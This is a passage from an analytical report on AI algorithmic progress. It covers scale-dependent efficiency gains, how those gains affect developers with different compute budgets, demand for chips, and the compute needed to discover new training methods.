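| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three independent changes together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The combined gain of about 3.5 shows that better methods can help a lot even in very small models. The results are weaker evidence for the classification. The supposedly independent changes lost about half of their combined benefit when the model roughly doubled in size, while the dependent ones went from harmful to nearly neutral. Two sizes are too few to tell whether either trend continues. The listed gain for the larger model with sparse attention is also hard to understand, because it is below 1 even though that model reached a lower loss than the unaltered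 one (3.418 against 3.542).

Multi-query attention is a poor test case because its main purpose is to make a finished model more efficient to run, which training loss doesn't measure. A critic raised this objection under the LessWrong version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an essay about the research. Multi-query attention improves efficiency by sharing some of the stored information between parallel parts of the attention mechanism.

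Josephson (2025), a member of the research team, goes further than the experiments in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributing "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative historical gain to compute-dependent advances without giving a calculation. The midpoints of the team's ranges give a little under 90% when the gains are compared on a logarithmic scale. That figure depends on which advances the team selected and on comparisons between models that also differed in other ways. Josephson acknowledges that the classification relies partly on the literature rather than tests at several scales, and that the study leaves out reinforcement learning and treats data as fixed.

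Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But a gain that grows with scale may be visible, or at least predictable, in small experiments. Classifying a method by how useful it is at different scales doesn't establish how much compute researchers needed to find it.

### Evidence for and against changing exponents

The 3,360-fold reconstruction relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes roughly 2e17 FLOP. A run of 1.3e22 FLOP is almost five orders of magnitude larger. Writing about the earlier version, Epoch AI called a similar extrapolation heroic and pointed out that the scale dependence might itself change with scale.

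Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the two exponents. They kept the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, changed the difference by 25% in each direction, and got totals from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

The power laws fit the experiments closely, with errors of at most 0.001 in the exponents. Poor tuning of the LSTMs is a bigger concern. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The MIT team tested some obvious changes and found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones, and that removing dropout, a standard safeguard against memorising the training text, improved the LSTM results.

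Exponents also vary between studies of the same kind of network. Published values for transformers include 0.092 and 0.154, which differ by more than twice as much as the exponents Gundlach and colleagues found for a transformer and an LSTM. They measured both networks on the same text with the same tokeniser, so differences in data cannot explain their result, though the gap could be larger or smaller on other data.

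Earlier research suggested that better architectures rarely change the exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that error fell as a power law with more data in every domain it tested, and that changes such as deeper networks lowered the curves without clearly making them steeper. Exponents for data are not directly comparable with exponents for compute, but the finding agrees with the MIT result that the modern and Retro Transformers have almost the same slope.

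*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) offers a theoretical reason. It argues that excess loss has one part inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of data and another inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters. Training compute is proportional to data times parameters, so at the best split both grow as the square root of compute, and excess loss falls as C^(−1/6). The paper attributes the exponents to general features of these models, such as the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities and the way many layers average out one another's errors. Details of the data and the architecture change only the coefficients, which correspond to a and b in the formula for f(C).

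Liu and Gore show that their law fits three families of language models, but they present universal exponents as a hypothesis that needs more testing. Even if they are right, moving from LSTMs to transformers could change the exponent, because part of the explanation concerns how transformer layers work. Their law applies to large, well-trained models, and its exponent of about 0.167 is much higher than the 0.093 that the MIT team measured in tiny models. If exponents differ this much between small and large models, extending the small-model curves to 2023 budgets is risky.

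There is also direct evidence that some changes make the curve steeper. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) mentions that, in networks that predict the forces between atoms, building in the problem's symmetries changed the scaling exponents for parameters, data and compute.

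*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent test within transformers. Its main method starts training with a shallower network, then partway through copies the middle layers and trains the copies separately, so the model gets deeper once it has learned the simpler patterns. The method also rescales the signals between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier representation of the text. Its gain over a standard transformer rose from 1.30 at 1e18 FLOP to 1.55 at 1e20 FLOP.

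Chen and colleagues then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using about 1.2e21 FLOP, eight times the largest budget they had used to fit the curve. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. They did not train a standard transformer at that size, so the estimated gain of 1.8 still relies on extrapolating the standard model's curve. They project a gain of 2.7 at 1e25 FLOP. A hundredfold rise in compute multiplied the gain by about 1.2 in their experiments, much less than the 3.6 for the switch from LSTMs.

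Their results also explain why earlier studies might have missed such effects. When they applied the standard transformer's training settings to one of the new designs, its better exponent disappeared. An architecture may therefore need its own tuning before its advantage shows. Tuning is also a reason for caution about the LSTM comparison, because a badly tuned baseline can make a new method's curve look steeper than it is. Other improvements do seem to be constant. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which the Muon optimiser saved about the same fraction of compute at every size when its settings were scaled correctly.

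The evidence on mixture-of-experts models conflicts more sharply. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows as a power of compute, and predicted a more than sevenfold gain for one design at 1e22 FLOP. To test the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. This result supports the predicted size of the gain in large runs, but one pair of models can't show how fast the gain grows with compute.

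A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), finds the same scaling exponents as for dense networks when it counts only the parameters in use, and finds that in some cases adding experts mainly changes the constants. If Tian and colleagues are right, however, the gain over dense models grows with compute. The flat twofold gain in the MIT reconstruction would then be too low for large runs, and the example in which progress relative to dense transformers is zero would no longer hold.

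There is good evidence that transformers scale better than LSTMs, and some later changes probably make the scaling curve a little steeper. Most refinements seem to give a similar gain whatever the size of the training run. The 88% share is plausible for pretraining up to 2023, but it depends on exponents measured at small scale and doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that developers have added since.

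Scale may matter in reinforcement learning too. Training can reward a model only for tasks it already completes some of the time, so reinforcement learning may hardly work in very small models. Epoch AI points to a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. But nobody has published anything like f(C) for this stage of training.

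### What scale dependence does and does not imply

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the MIT results in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* to estimate how much efficiency would have risen if training compute had stopped growing. On the figures from the earlier version, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, so progress after that switch would have been much slower still.

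A method whose gain depends on scale can therefore still bring a large one-time improvement when compute is fixed, as the transformer did. But the gain then stays at f(C), and further progress has to come from another method. Some gains shrink as runs grow. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that removing low-quality text helps in small runs but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

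One draft international agreement to limit AI development would cap training runs at 1e24 FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, partly on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Forethought argues that if much of this decline depended on larger training runs, the cap would work better than expected and the research restrictions would be less necessary.

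The opposite policy, letting training runs grow while trying to hold back algorithms, would be harder to carry out, because the advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes more obvious as runs get larger. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without discovering transformers. Even a badly implemented transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good implementation, and researchers would hardly overlook that.

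Scale dependence could count for or against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Past progress at a fixed size was slower than people thought, so the simplest forecast is that future progress with fixed compute will be slow too. But Forethought notes that if each new range of compute makes different methods worthwhile, the methods available at 1e27 or 1e32 FLOP may be much better or worse than those researchers found at smaller sizes.

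*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the pessimistic case with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, C) · C

A is the quality of the algorithms and C is training compute, in suitable units. Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals C. After that, capability stays at C² until the developer buys more chips.

The same paper gives a reason not to extend this pattern into the future. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because developers were paying for ever larger runs. Nobody had much reason to look for methods that keep improving small runs, although university researchers with few chips do this to some extent. If compute stopped growing, more researchers would have a reason to look for such methods, and they might find some. The past decade isn't evidence of how well they would do, because training compute grew throughout it.

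## What an efficiency gain does for developers with little compute and with much

People describe algorithmic progress both as a replacement for compute and as a multiplier of it. The two descriptions are equivalent when a gain is the same at every scale. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency times physical compute (E = A × C), so a developer with a higher A can get the same capability from fewer chips or a stronger model from the same chips. On a graph of capability against compute, like the ones in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the horizontal distance between the old and new curves is the compute saved, and the vertical distance is the capability gained.

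### One tenfold gain, two budgets

Suppose a small developer trains with 1e24 FLOP and a large one with 1e26, and a better algorithm makes both ten times as efficient. Their effective compute rises to 1e25 and 1e27 FLOP, so the large developer still has a hundred times as much.

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, both developers also improve by the same amount. With the slope of 0.168 that Ho and colleagues estimated, each gains 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 capability units. The gap between them stays at 0.77 units, about 17 months of frontier progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured.

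The gain still lets the two developers do different things. Suppose a model can do some useful job once its effective compute reaches 1e25. The gain lets the small developer do that job, which the large one could already do. It also lets the large developer do a harder job that takes 1e27. If neither buys more chips, the small developer can't do the harder job until efficiency improves another hundredfold. That takes two years if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and a little over four if it improves threefold.

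The gap widens if the gain grows with scale. In the earlier example, a new method raises the scaling exponent from 0.05 to 0.06, so the gain grows as the new method's compute to the power 0.2. If the gain is tenfold at 1e24 FLOP, it is about 25-fold at 1e26. The large developer then has 250 times the small one's effective compute, measured against the old method, and the capability gap is a fifth wider. The small developer is no worse off in absolute terms, since it still gets its whole tenfold gain.

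With the exponents the MIT team measured for LSTMs and transformers, a hundredfold difference in chips becomes roughly a 600-fold difference in effective compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with less. That conclusion is based mostly on the switch to transformers, and later refinements probably left the gap about the same.

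### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names two effects of improved efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the actors with the biggest budgets can reach levels nobody has reached before. Because the paper counts budgets in dollars instead of FLOP, cheaper hardware produces both effects too. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

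One example has three kinds of actor: large investors in compute, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little. The large investors are the first to train a model with a given capability. Later efficiency improvements bring it within reach of the companies and finally of the individuals, but by then the large investors have much more capable models. The example assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets the same improvements. In practice the leaders have raised their budgets faster than anyone else, which widens the gap.

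Some techniques produce much more of one effect than the other. Distillation mostly widens access, while a better network design can do both.

The access effect has recently been very rapid. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The frontier also keeps advancing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the most capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025.

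These lags are poor evidence of what a small developer can train for itself. Somebody who downloads a model benefits from the training budget of the company that released it, which may have been large. The original access effect concerns the cost of training, which people who download a public release avoid.

The performance effect also weakens where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a voice-controlled device with twenty commands would be no more useful if it recognized rare words. Once the leader reaches that point, further efficiency gains only help the others catch up.

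### Whether efficiency raises or lowers spending on chips

After DeepSeek released its cheaply trained models, many commentators predicted that developers would buy fewer chips. Matthew Barnett argued the opposite in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* (2025). Who is right depends on how strongly demand responds to price.

If methods improve tenfold and chips cost the same, the price p of a unit of effective compute falls to a tenth. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, then

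spending ∝ p^(1 − ε)

Spending rises as the price falls only if ε is greater than 1, a condition that *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) also sets out. A tenfold price cut roughly triples spending if ε is 1.5 and reduces it by about two thirds if ε is 0.5. Since the price of a chip has not changed, the number of chips people buy changes by the same factor as spending.

Barnett states the condition in terms of the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy. If the elasticity is above 1, cheaper AI takes a larger share of the economy, because buyers use it in place of other things, especially human labour. If it is below 1, AI's share shrinks.

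Defenders of heavy chip spending often cite the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Barnett does not rely on it, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use. The evidence from computing is mixed. The cost of a calculation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then shrank as a share of GDP after the dot-com crash. One explanation for the decline is saturation, since a second mobile phone is not much use to somebody who already has one.

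AI could saturate in the same way if it stalled at the level of a good chatbot, but Barnett expects it to automate much of human work. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so hardware's share could rise roughly a hundredfold.

Barnett's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than 1,000-fold while algorithms improved quickly. This disproves the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't measure the elasticity, because investors may have spent more for other reasons, such as the hope of much better models later.

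The 2026 figures show no sign of cutbacks either. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion for the year, though not all of it on AI. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

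Direct estimates of demand show a weaker response to price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate short-run price elasticities just above 1 and see "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects". At an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold price cut would raise spending by only 26%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies' models, describes demand as inelastic overall. It also finds that some very cheap models attracted enough extra use to raise total token consumption, but this is a weaker result than a rise in spending, because a price cut raises token use whenever demand responds to price at all.

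I would expect short-run estimates to be too low, since customers need time to build products around cheaper models.

They also miss that buyers have largely used the savings to get better models for the same money. In a 2025 talk of the same title at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Fradkin reported that the average price customers paid per token had stayed fairly flat even as the price per unit of intelligence fell. A 2026 journal article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimates that fall at roughly a thousandfold. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes them as adding that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Demand for capability may therefore be more elastic than demand for tokens of a fixed quality.

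### The case that a compute lead loses its value

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a rapidly growing lead in compute will eventually be worth little. Their "meek" models are those with a small, fixed budget. They assume that loss follows

L = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155)

and that everyone benefits equally from hardware that gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Both developers start with $1,000, or about 1e20 FLOP. The meek developer never spends more than that on a model, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. After t years the difference in loss is

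ΔL = 1070 · [(3.9^t · 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t · 10^20)^(−0.155)]

The difference peaks at about 0.20 after a little more than three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much, and to 0.01 after twenty. Nobody could sustain that spending for twenty years, because the last model would cost more than $100 trillion, but slower growth in the leader's spending would only help the meek developer. The timing is less certain than the direction. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the difference peaks after about ten years.

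The gap in loss shrinks, while the gap in the earlier example stayed the same, because the two examples measure performance differently. Loss has a floor, so two developers approaching it must end up close together. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that this happens with any measure that has an upper limit. If a measure has no upper limit and grows reasonably regularly, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A capability score that rises with log C grows faster than that, so the gap remains.

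When two models improve by the same factor, the gap between their error rates can shrink while the gap between the task lengths they can handle grows. Suppose a model fails each step of a task independently with probability e, and one failure ruins the task. The longest task it completes at least half the time has about 0.69/e steps. A model with a 1% error rate can manage 69 steps, and one with a 0.5% error rate can manage 138. If both cut their error rates tenfold, those lengths become 693 and 1,386 steps. The better model's lead in error rate shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points, but its lead in task length grows from 69 to 693 steps.

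The table applies this to the developers with 1e24 and 1e26 FLOP, using the loss formula above. It assumes that task length is inversely proportional to the excess loss, and sets the small developer's initial task length at 1.

| Measure | Gap before the tenfold gain | Gap after it | Effect of one extra chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.104 | 0.073 | 30% smaller |
| Capability, rising with log E | 0.77 | 0.77 | Unchanged |
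| Task length | 1.04 | 1.49 | 43% larger |

So whether an algorithmic gain makes chips more valuable depends on what the developer wants from its model. Some evidence suggests that task length behaves like the last row. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that the length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, along with compute. But the simple model ignores an AI agent's ability to notice and correct mistakes, so task length may not follow the error rate this closely.

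A small advantage can also be worth a lot in competition. Pilz and colleagues give trading and lawsuits as examples where being slightly better than the opponent brings most of the reward. In chess, a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so more compute adds nothing against a human, though it may still help against another engine. A leader may also keep its customers after its models stop being better, because switching is inconvenient. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models processed 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at about six times the price of open ones. Some of those customers may be paying for a small lead in quality, and others for reliability or convenience.

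Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may not hold for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The argument relies on models approaching the limit of what they can learn from a fixed body of human text, and these methods change what the models learn from. It also assumes that everyone shares algorithmic progress. If leaders keep their best methods private, other developers catch up more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues show that these developers still converge with the leaders on measures with a ceiling, as long as some progress spreads.

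Efficiency gains help people who only want to run a model catch up faster than people who want to train one. If the cost of inference falls tenfold, they can afford to run a model ten times as large, which a developer would normally train with a hundred times the compute. Consistent with this, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have moved closer to the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. However, that test has a maximum score, so some convergence was inevitable.

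A developer with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model, even if each answer is no better. Letting one copy think for longer brings diminishing returns, but copies working on separate tasks can all be useful until the tasks run out. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much economic value the extra copies would add. It could be large even when every developer has an equally good model, and the tasks could include AI research.

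## How much compute it takes to discover a better algorithm

Researchers usually have to test a change to a model to find out whether it will make training more efficient. Many changes don't help, so a laboratory that has the compute to run more tests should find more of the changes that do. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Tadepalli adds that the compute is only useful if researchers have ideas worth testing.

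The evidence on how much compute a discovery takes seems to conflict. The experiments in published papers often use very little compute by the standards of a large developer. Yet these developers use several times as much compute for the rest of their research as for the final training runs of the models they release.

### From a small test to the final run

Suppose a laboratory has 400 ideas for improving its training method and plans a final run of 1e25 FLOP. It can't try every idea at full size, so it tests them all in small models and drops nine out of ten. Then it tests the remaining 40 with a hundred times as much compute per run, and again drops nine out of ten. The numbers in the table are invented. The last column assumes 20,000 chips working at about a quarter of an H800's peak speed.

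| Stage | Ideas | Runs per idea | FLOP per run | Total FLOP | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tests | 400 | 5 | 1e19 | 2e22 | 1 hour |
| Medium tests | 40 | 5 | 1e21 | 2e23 | 11 hours |
| Large tests | 4 | 5 | 1e23 | 2e24 | 4.6 days |
| Final run | one recipe | 1 | 1e25 | 1e25 | 23 days |

The experiments take 2.2e24 FLOP, or 22% as much compute as the final run, and the large tests of four ideas account for 90% of that. Each stage uses 10 times as much compute as the one before it, because one idea in ten survives and each run uses 100 times as much compute. If the laboratory kept one idea in five instead, the experiments would take 8.4e24 FLOP, nearly as much as the final run. A laboratory that can reject bad ideas early therefore needs far fewer chips for its experiments.

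One of the 400 ideas might be a new rule for choosing which parts of a mixture-of-experts model process each token. A researcher writes the code, fixes the bugs and trains five small models with different learning rates, because the old method's best rate may not suit the new one. If the results look good, the researcher repeats the test at larger sizes, where the code also has to run across many chips. An idea that passes the large tests still has to help when combined with the others, since gains from separate changes often overlap. The laboratory therefore trains at least one fairly large model with all the chosen changes before it commits to the final run. Epoch AI notes that people often call such experiments "derisking runs".

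The experiments would occupy the cluster for only about five days, but in practice they take much longer. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), AI researchers said that the slow part of a small experiment is usually writing the code. They fix most bugs at smaller sizes, so the slow part of a large experiment is waiting for the runs to finish. One researcher described a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Denain and Wu mention failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. More chips shorten the queue and the runs, but not the time it takes to write the code.

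### Why small tests can mislead

Dropping ideas after a small test only makes sense if the best ideas in small models are also the best in large ones. Davidson gives a made-up example in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 1e20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 1e25. An idea with a constant 1.5-fold gain would easily beat mixture-of-experts in the small test but be less than half as useful in the final run.

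A 1.1-fold gain is also hard to detect. The loss formula in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* implies that it lowers the loss at 1e20 FLOP by only about 0.012, so researchers may need repeated runs to tell it from random variation between runs. One of Forethought's interviewees thought this kind of noise limits how good anyone can become at choosing experiments.

Some methods may not improve small models. Another interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that tested it only on small models could discard a method that later proved essential.

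Chen and colleagues also found that a new design can lose its advantage when trained with the old design's settings. A fair comparison therefore needs several runs per method at each size to find good settings. Five runs at 1e19 FLOP cost about $110 at the H800 rates used earlier in this report, but five runs at 1e23 FLOP cost over $1 million. Laboratories can save most of that if the best settings change predictably with size, because they can then tune small models and calculate the settings for large ones.

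Scaling curves let researchers learn from small runs without assuming that the method that does better at small scale will also do better at large scale. They might train the old and new methods at 1e19, 1e20, 1e21 and 1e22 FLOP, fit a curve to each, and extrapolate both curves to 1e25 FLOP. The eight runs take 2.2e22 FLOP in total, about 0.2% of one full-size run. Researchers can see whether the new method has a steeper curve even if it does worse in the smallest runs.

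The weak point is the extrapolation. Suppose the fit is accurate at 1e22 FLOP but the estimated exponent of the new method is wrong by δ. At 1e25 FLOP, the predicted excess loss is then wrong by a factor of 10^(3δ), and the estimated compute-equivalent gain is wrong by a factor of about

10^(3δ/α)

With α = 0.15, an error of 0.005 in the exponent changes the estimated gain by 26%, enough to make a slightly harmful change look like a 1.2-fold improvement. Curves also can't predict the benefit of a method that has no effect until models reach a certain size. For both reasons, laboratories still run some large tests.

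### The compute behind 36 published innovations

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute researchers have used to develop new methods. (He is not the Matthew Barnett whose argument about chip spending appears in the previous section.) The study lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the estimated compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it.

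Barnett also recorded the hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could do. Some innovations need many chips at once but hardly any training. ZeRO, for example, spreads the data that a chip must hold during training across many chips, so that larger models fit. It doesn't change the math, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that it still learns. But the researchers tested it on hardware with the capacity of about 50 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used for comparison. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations.

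The table shows some of the others, with costs at the same H800 rates as before.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the original paper | Approximate cost at those rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (a way of splitting text into tokens) | 2015 | 9.0e18 | $20 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0e19 | $90 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2e20 | $1,400 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05e23 | $240,000 |
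| Multi-head latent attention (a memory-saving form of attention) | 2024 | 1.56e23 | $350,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.85e23 | $870,000 |

Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop them grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year. Performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of this growth. The implied cost of the experiments behind an innovation nearly doubled each year.

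This trend doesn't prove that better algorithms have become harder to find, because researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments. Barnett found that the papers with more hardware also used more operations. Large developers' budgets are also growing faster than the trend. Compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so both companies could develop more innovations every year even if the compute needed for each one kept doubling.

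Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. Capping the operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half, as would capping the hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That conclusion looks weaker given the dates. In Barnett's table, a cap of 2e21 FLOP would have allowed 21 of the 36 entries, but none of the eight from 2024, the smallest of which used 2.76e21. The hardware result is weak evidence about the largest experiments, because thirteen entries have no hardware figure, including nine of the eleven that used more than 5e22 FLOP. On the other hand, researchers facing a cap would try to get the same answers from smaller runs, which Barnett notes the calculation ignores.

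If the trends continue, developing the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1e24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. This is a lot for a university but very little for a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so half of its chips could have supported more than 800 projects of that size at once. A single discovery is therefore unlikely to strain such a company's hardware, but its chips do limit how many ideas it can pursue at once.

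### What the published figures leave out

The catalogue contains only successes, leaving out failed experiments and early exploration that never reached a paper. How much this matters depends on when ideas fail. In the example with 400 ideas, an idea that passes every test uses about 5e23 FLOP. If all four ideas in the large tests succeed, the failures add only 10% to the compute used per success. If just one succeeds, the laboratory has used 4.4 times as much compute as that idea's own tests required. Nobody outside the laboratories knows which case is more realistic, and Barnett suggests asking researchers.

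The figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but a more careful team might have made the same discoveries with less than these figures.

Finding a method can also take less compute than establishing that it is safe to use in a large run. For example, the original paper on fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to fill a gap in a text, used 6.55e22 FLOP, and DeepSeek later used 8.64e22 FLOP to check the method for itself. DeepSeek also used 1.74e23 FLOP for its own tests of multi-token prediction. The catalogue lists these checks as separate entries, so its 36 entries cover only 34 distinct ideas. It includes no follow-up work for most of the other ideas. In 2017, 4e19 FLOP was enough to show that the transformer translated well, but a laboratory deciding whether to use 1e25 FLOP to train one would want evidence from much larger models.

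Counting innovations equally hides how much they differ in value. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch to transformers accounted for 72% of the efficiency gain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The transformer's inventors did all the training for their paper on one machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla experiments used about 2,600 times as much compute and led to a 3.7-fold gain. This is strong evidence that the largest advances don't always need the largest experiments. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the transformer also built on earlier research that Barnett doesn't count, and researchers have to find the next such idea among many that fail.

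The catalogue also excludes innovations that closed developers have kept secret and everything after pretraining. In 2025, Barnett thought methods for those later stages might take less compute to develop, but warned that this could change as developers spent more on reinforcement learning.

### What researchers expected from 900 times more labour

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about what would happen if research labour became almost unlimited. It asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, the supply of chips for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had enough extra compute to run the copies.

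Most of the five interviewees expected the running time of experiments to become the main constraint. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. The square-root rule from Cotra's simple model gives a 30-fold speed-up for 900 times the labour, so the interviewees expected compute to hold research back more than that model implies.

The interviewees also saw many ways to get more out of the same chips. AI workers could watch every experiment continuously, stop the unpromising ones early and analyse results immediately. They could read the entire research literature, which no person can do. They could also avoid subtle mistakes, such as running a flawless experiment and then realising it addressed the wrong question. One interviewee thought avoiding such mistakes would save a lot of compute.

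The interviewees disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One thought that many people are already good at it and that past experiments offer limited guidance for new ones. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so choosing even modestly better would help greatly. They also disagreed about how well companies allocate chips. One view was that companies already do this well, especially for large experiments. The opposing view was that poor communication and conflicting incentives inside companies waste a lot of effort.

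Abundant labour would help most where experiments are small, because people spend more time coding them than running them. It would also favour work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning models for special purposes and improving the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. One interviewee would have assigned most of the AI workers to write better training data for the next model. A company short of compute for experiments could therefore change what it researches, although one interviewee expected diminishing returns after the easy gains.

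Five people are a very small sample, and Forethought found them through its own contacts. It thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They also spoke before companies had AI agents that could do much of this work. METR, which evaluates AI models, has since assessed Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarised that assessment as finding no bottlenecks so far. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this finding well. Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing fast, which would help prevent a shortage of experiments.

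### How laboratories divide their compute

Company budgets show what research costs, including its failures. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI took "several" to mean two, so it doubled the research figure and added it to the training figure to get $5 billion. It combined the two because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training. The reports drew on documents from September 2024, so they include projections for the end of that year.

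The $500 million figure for final training runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The lowest values give a total cost of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

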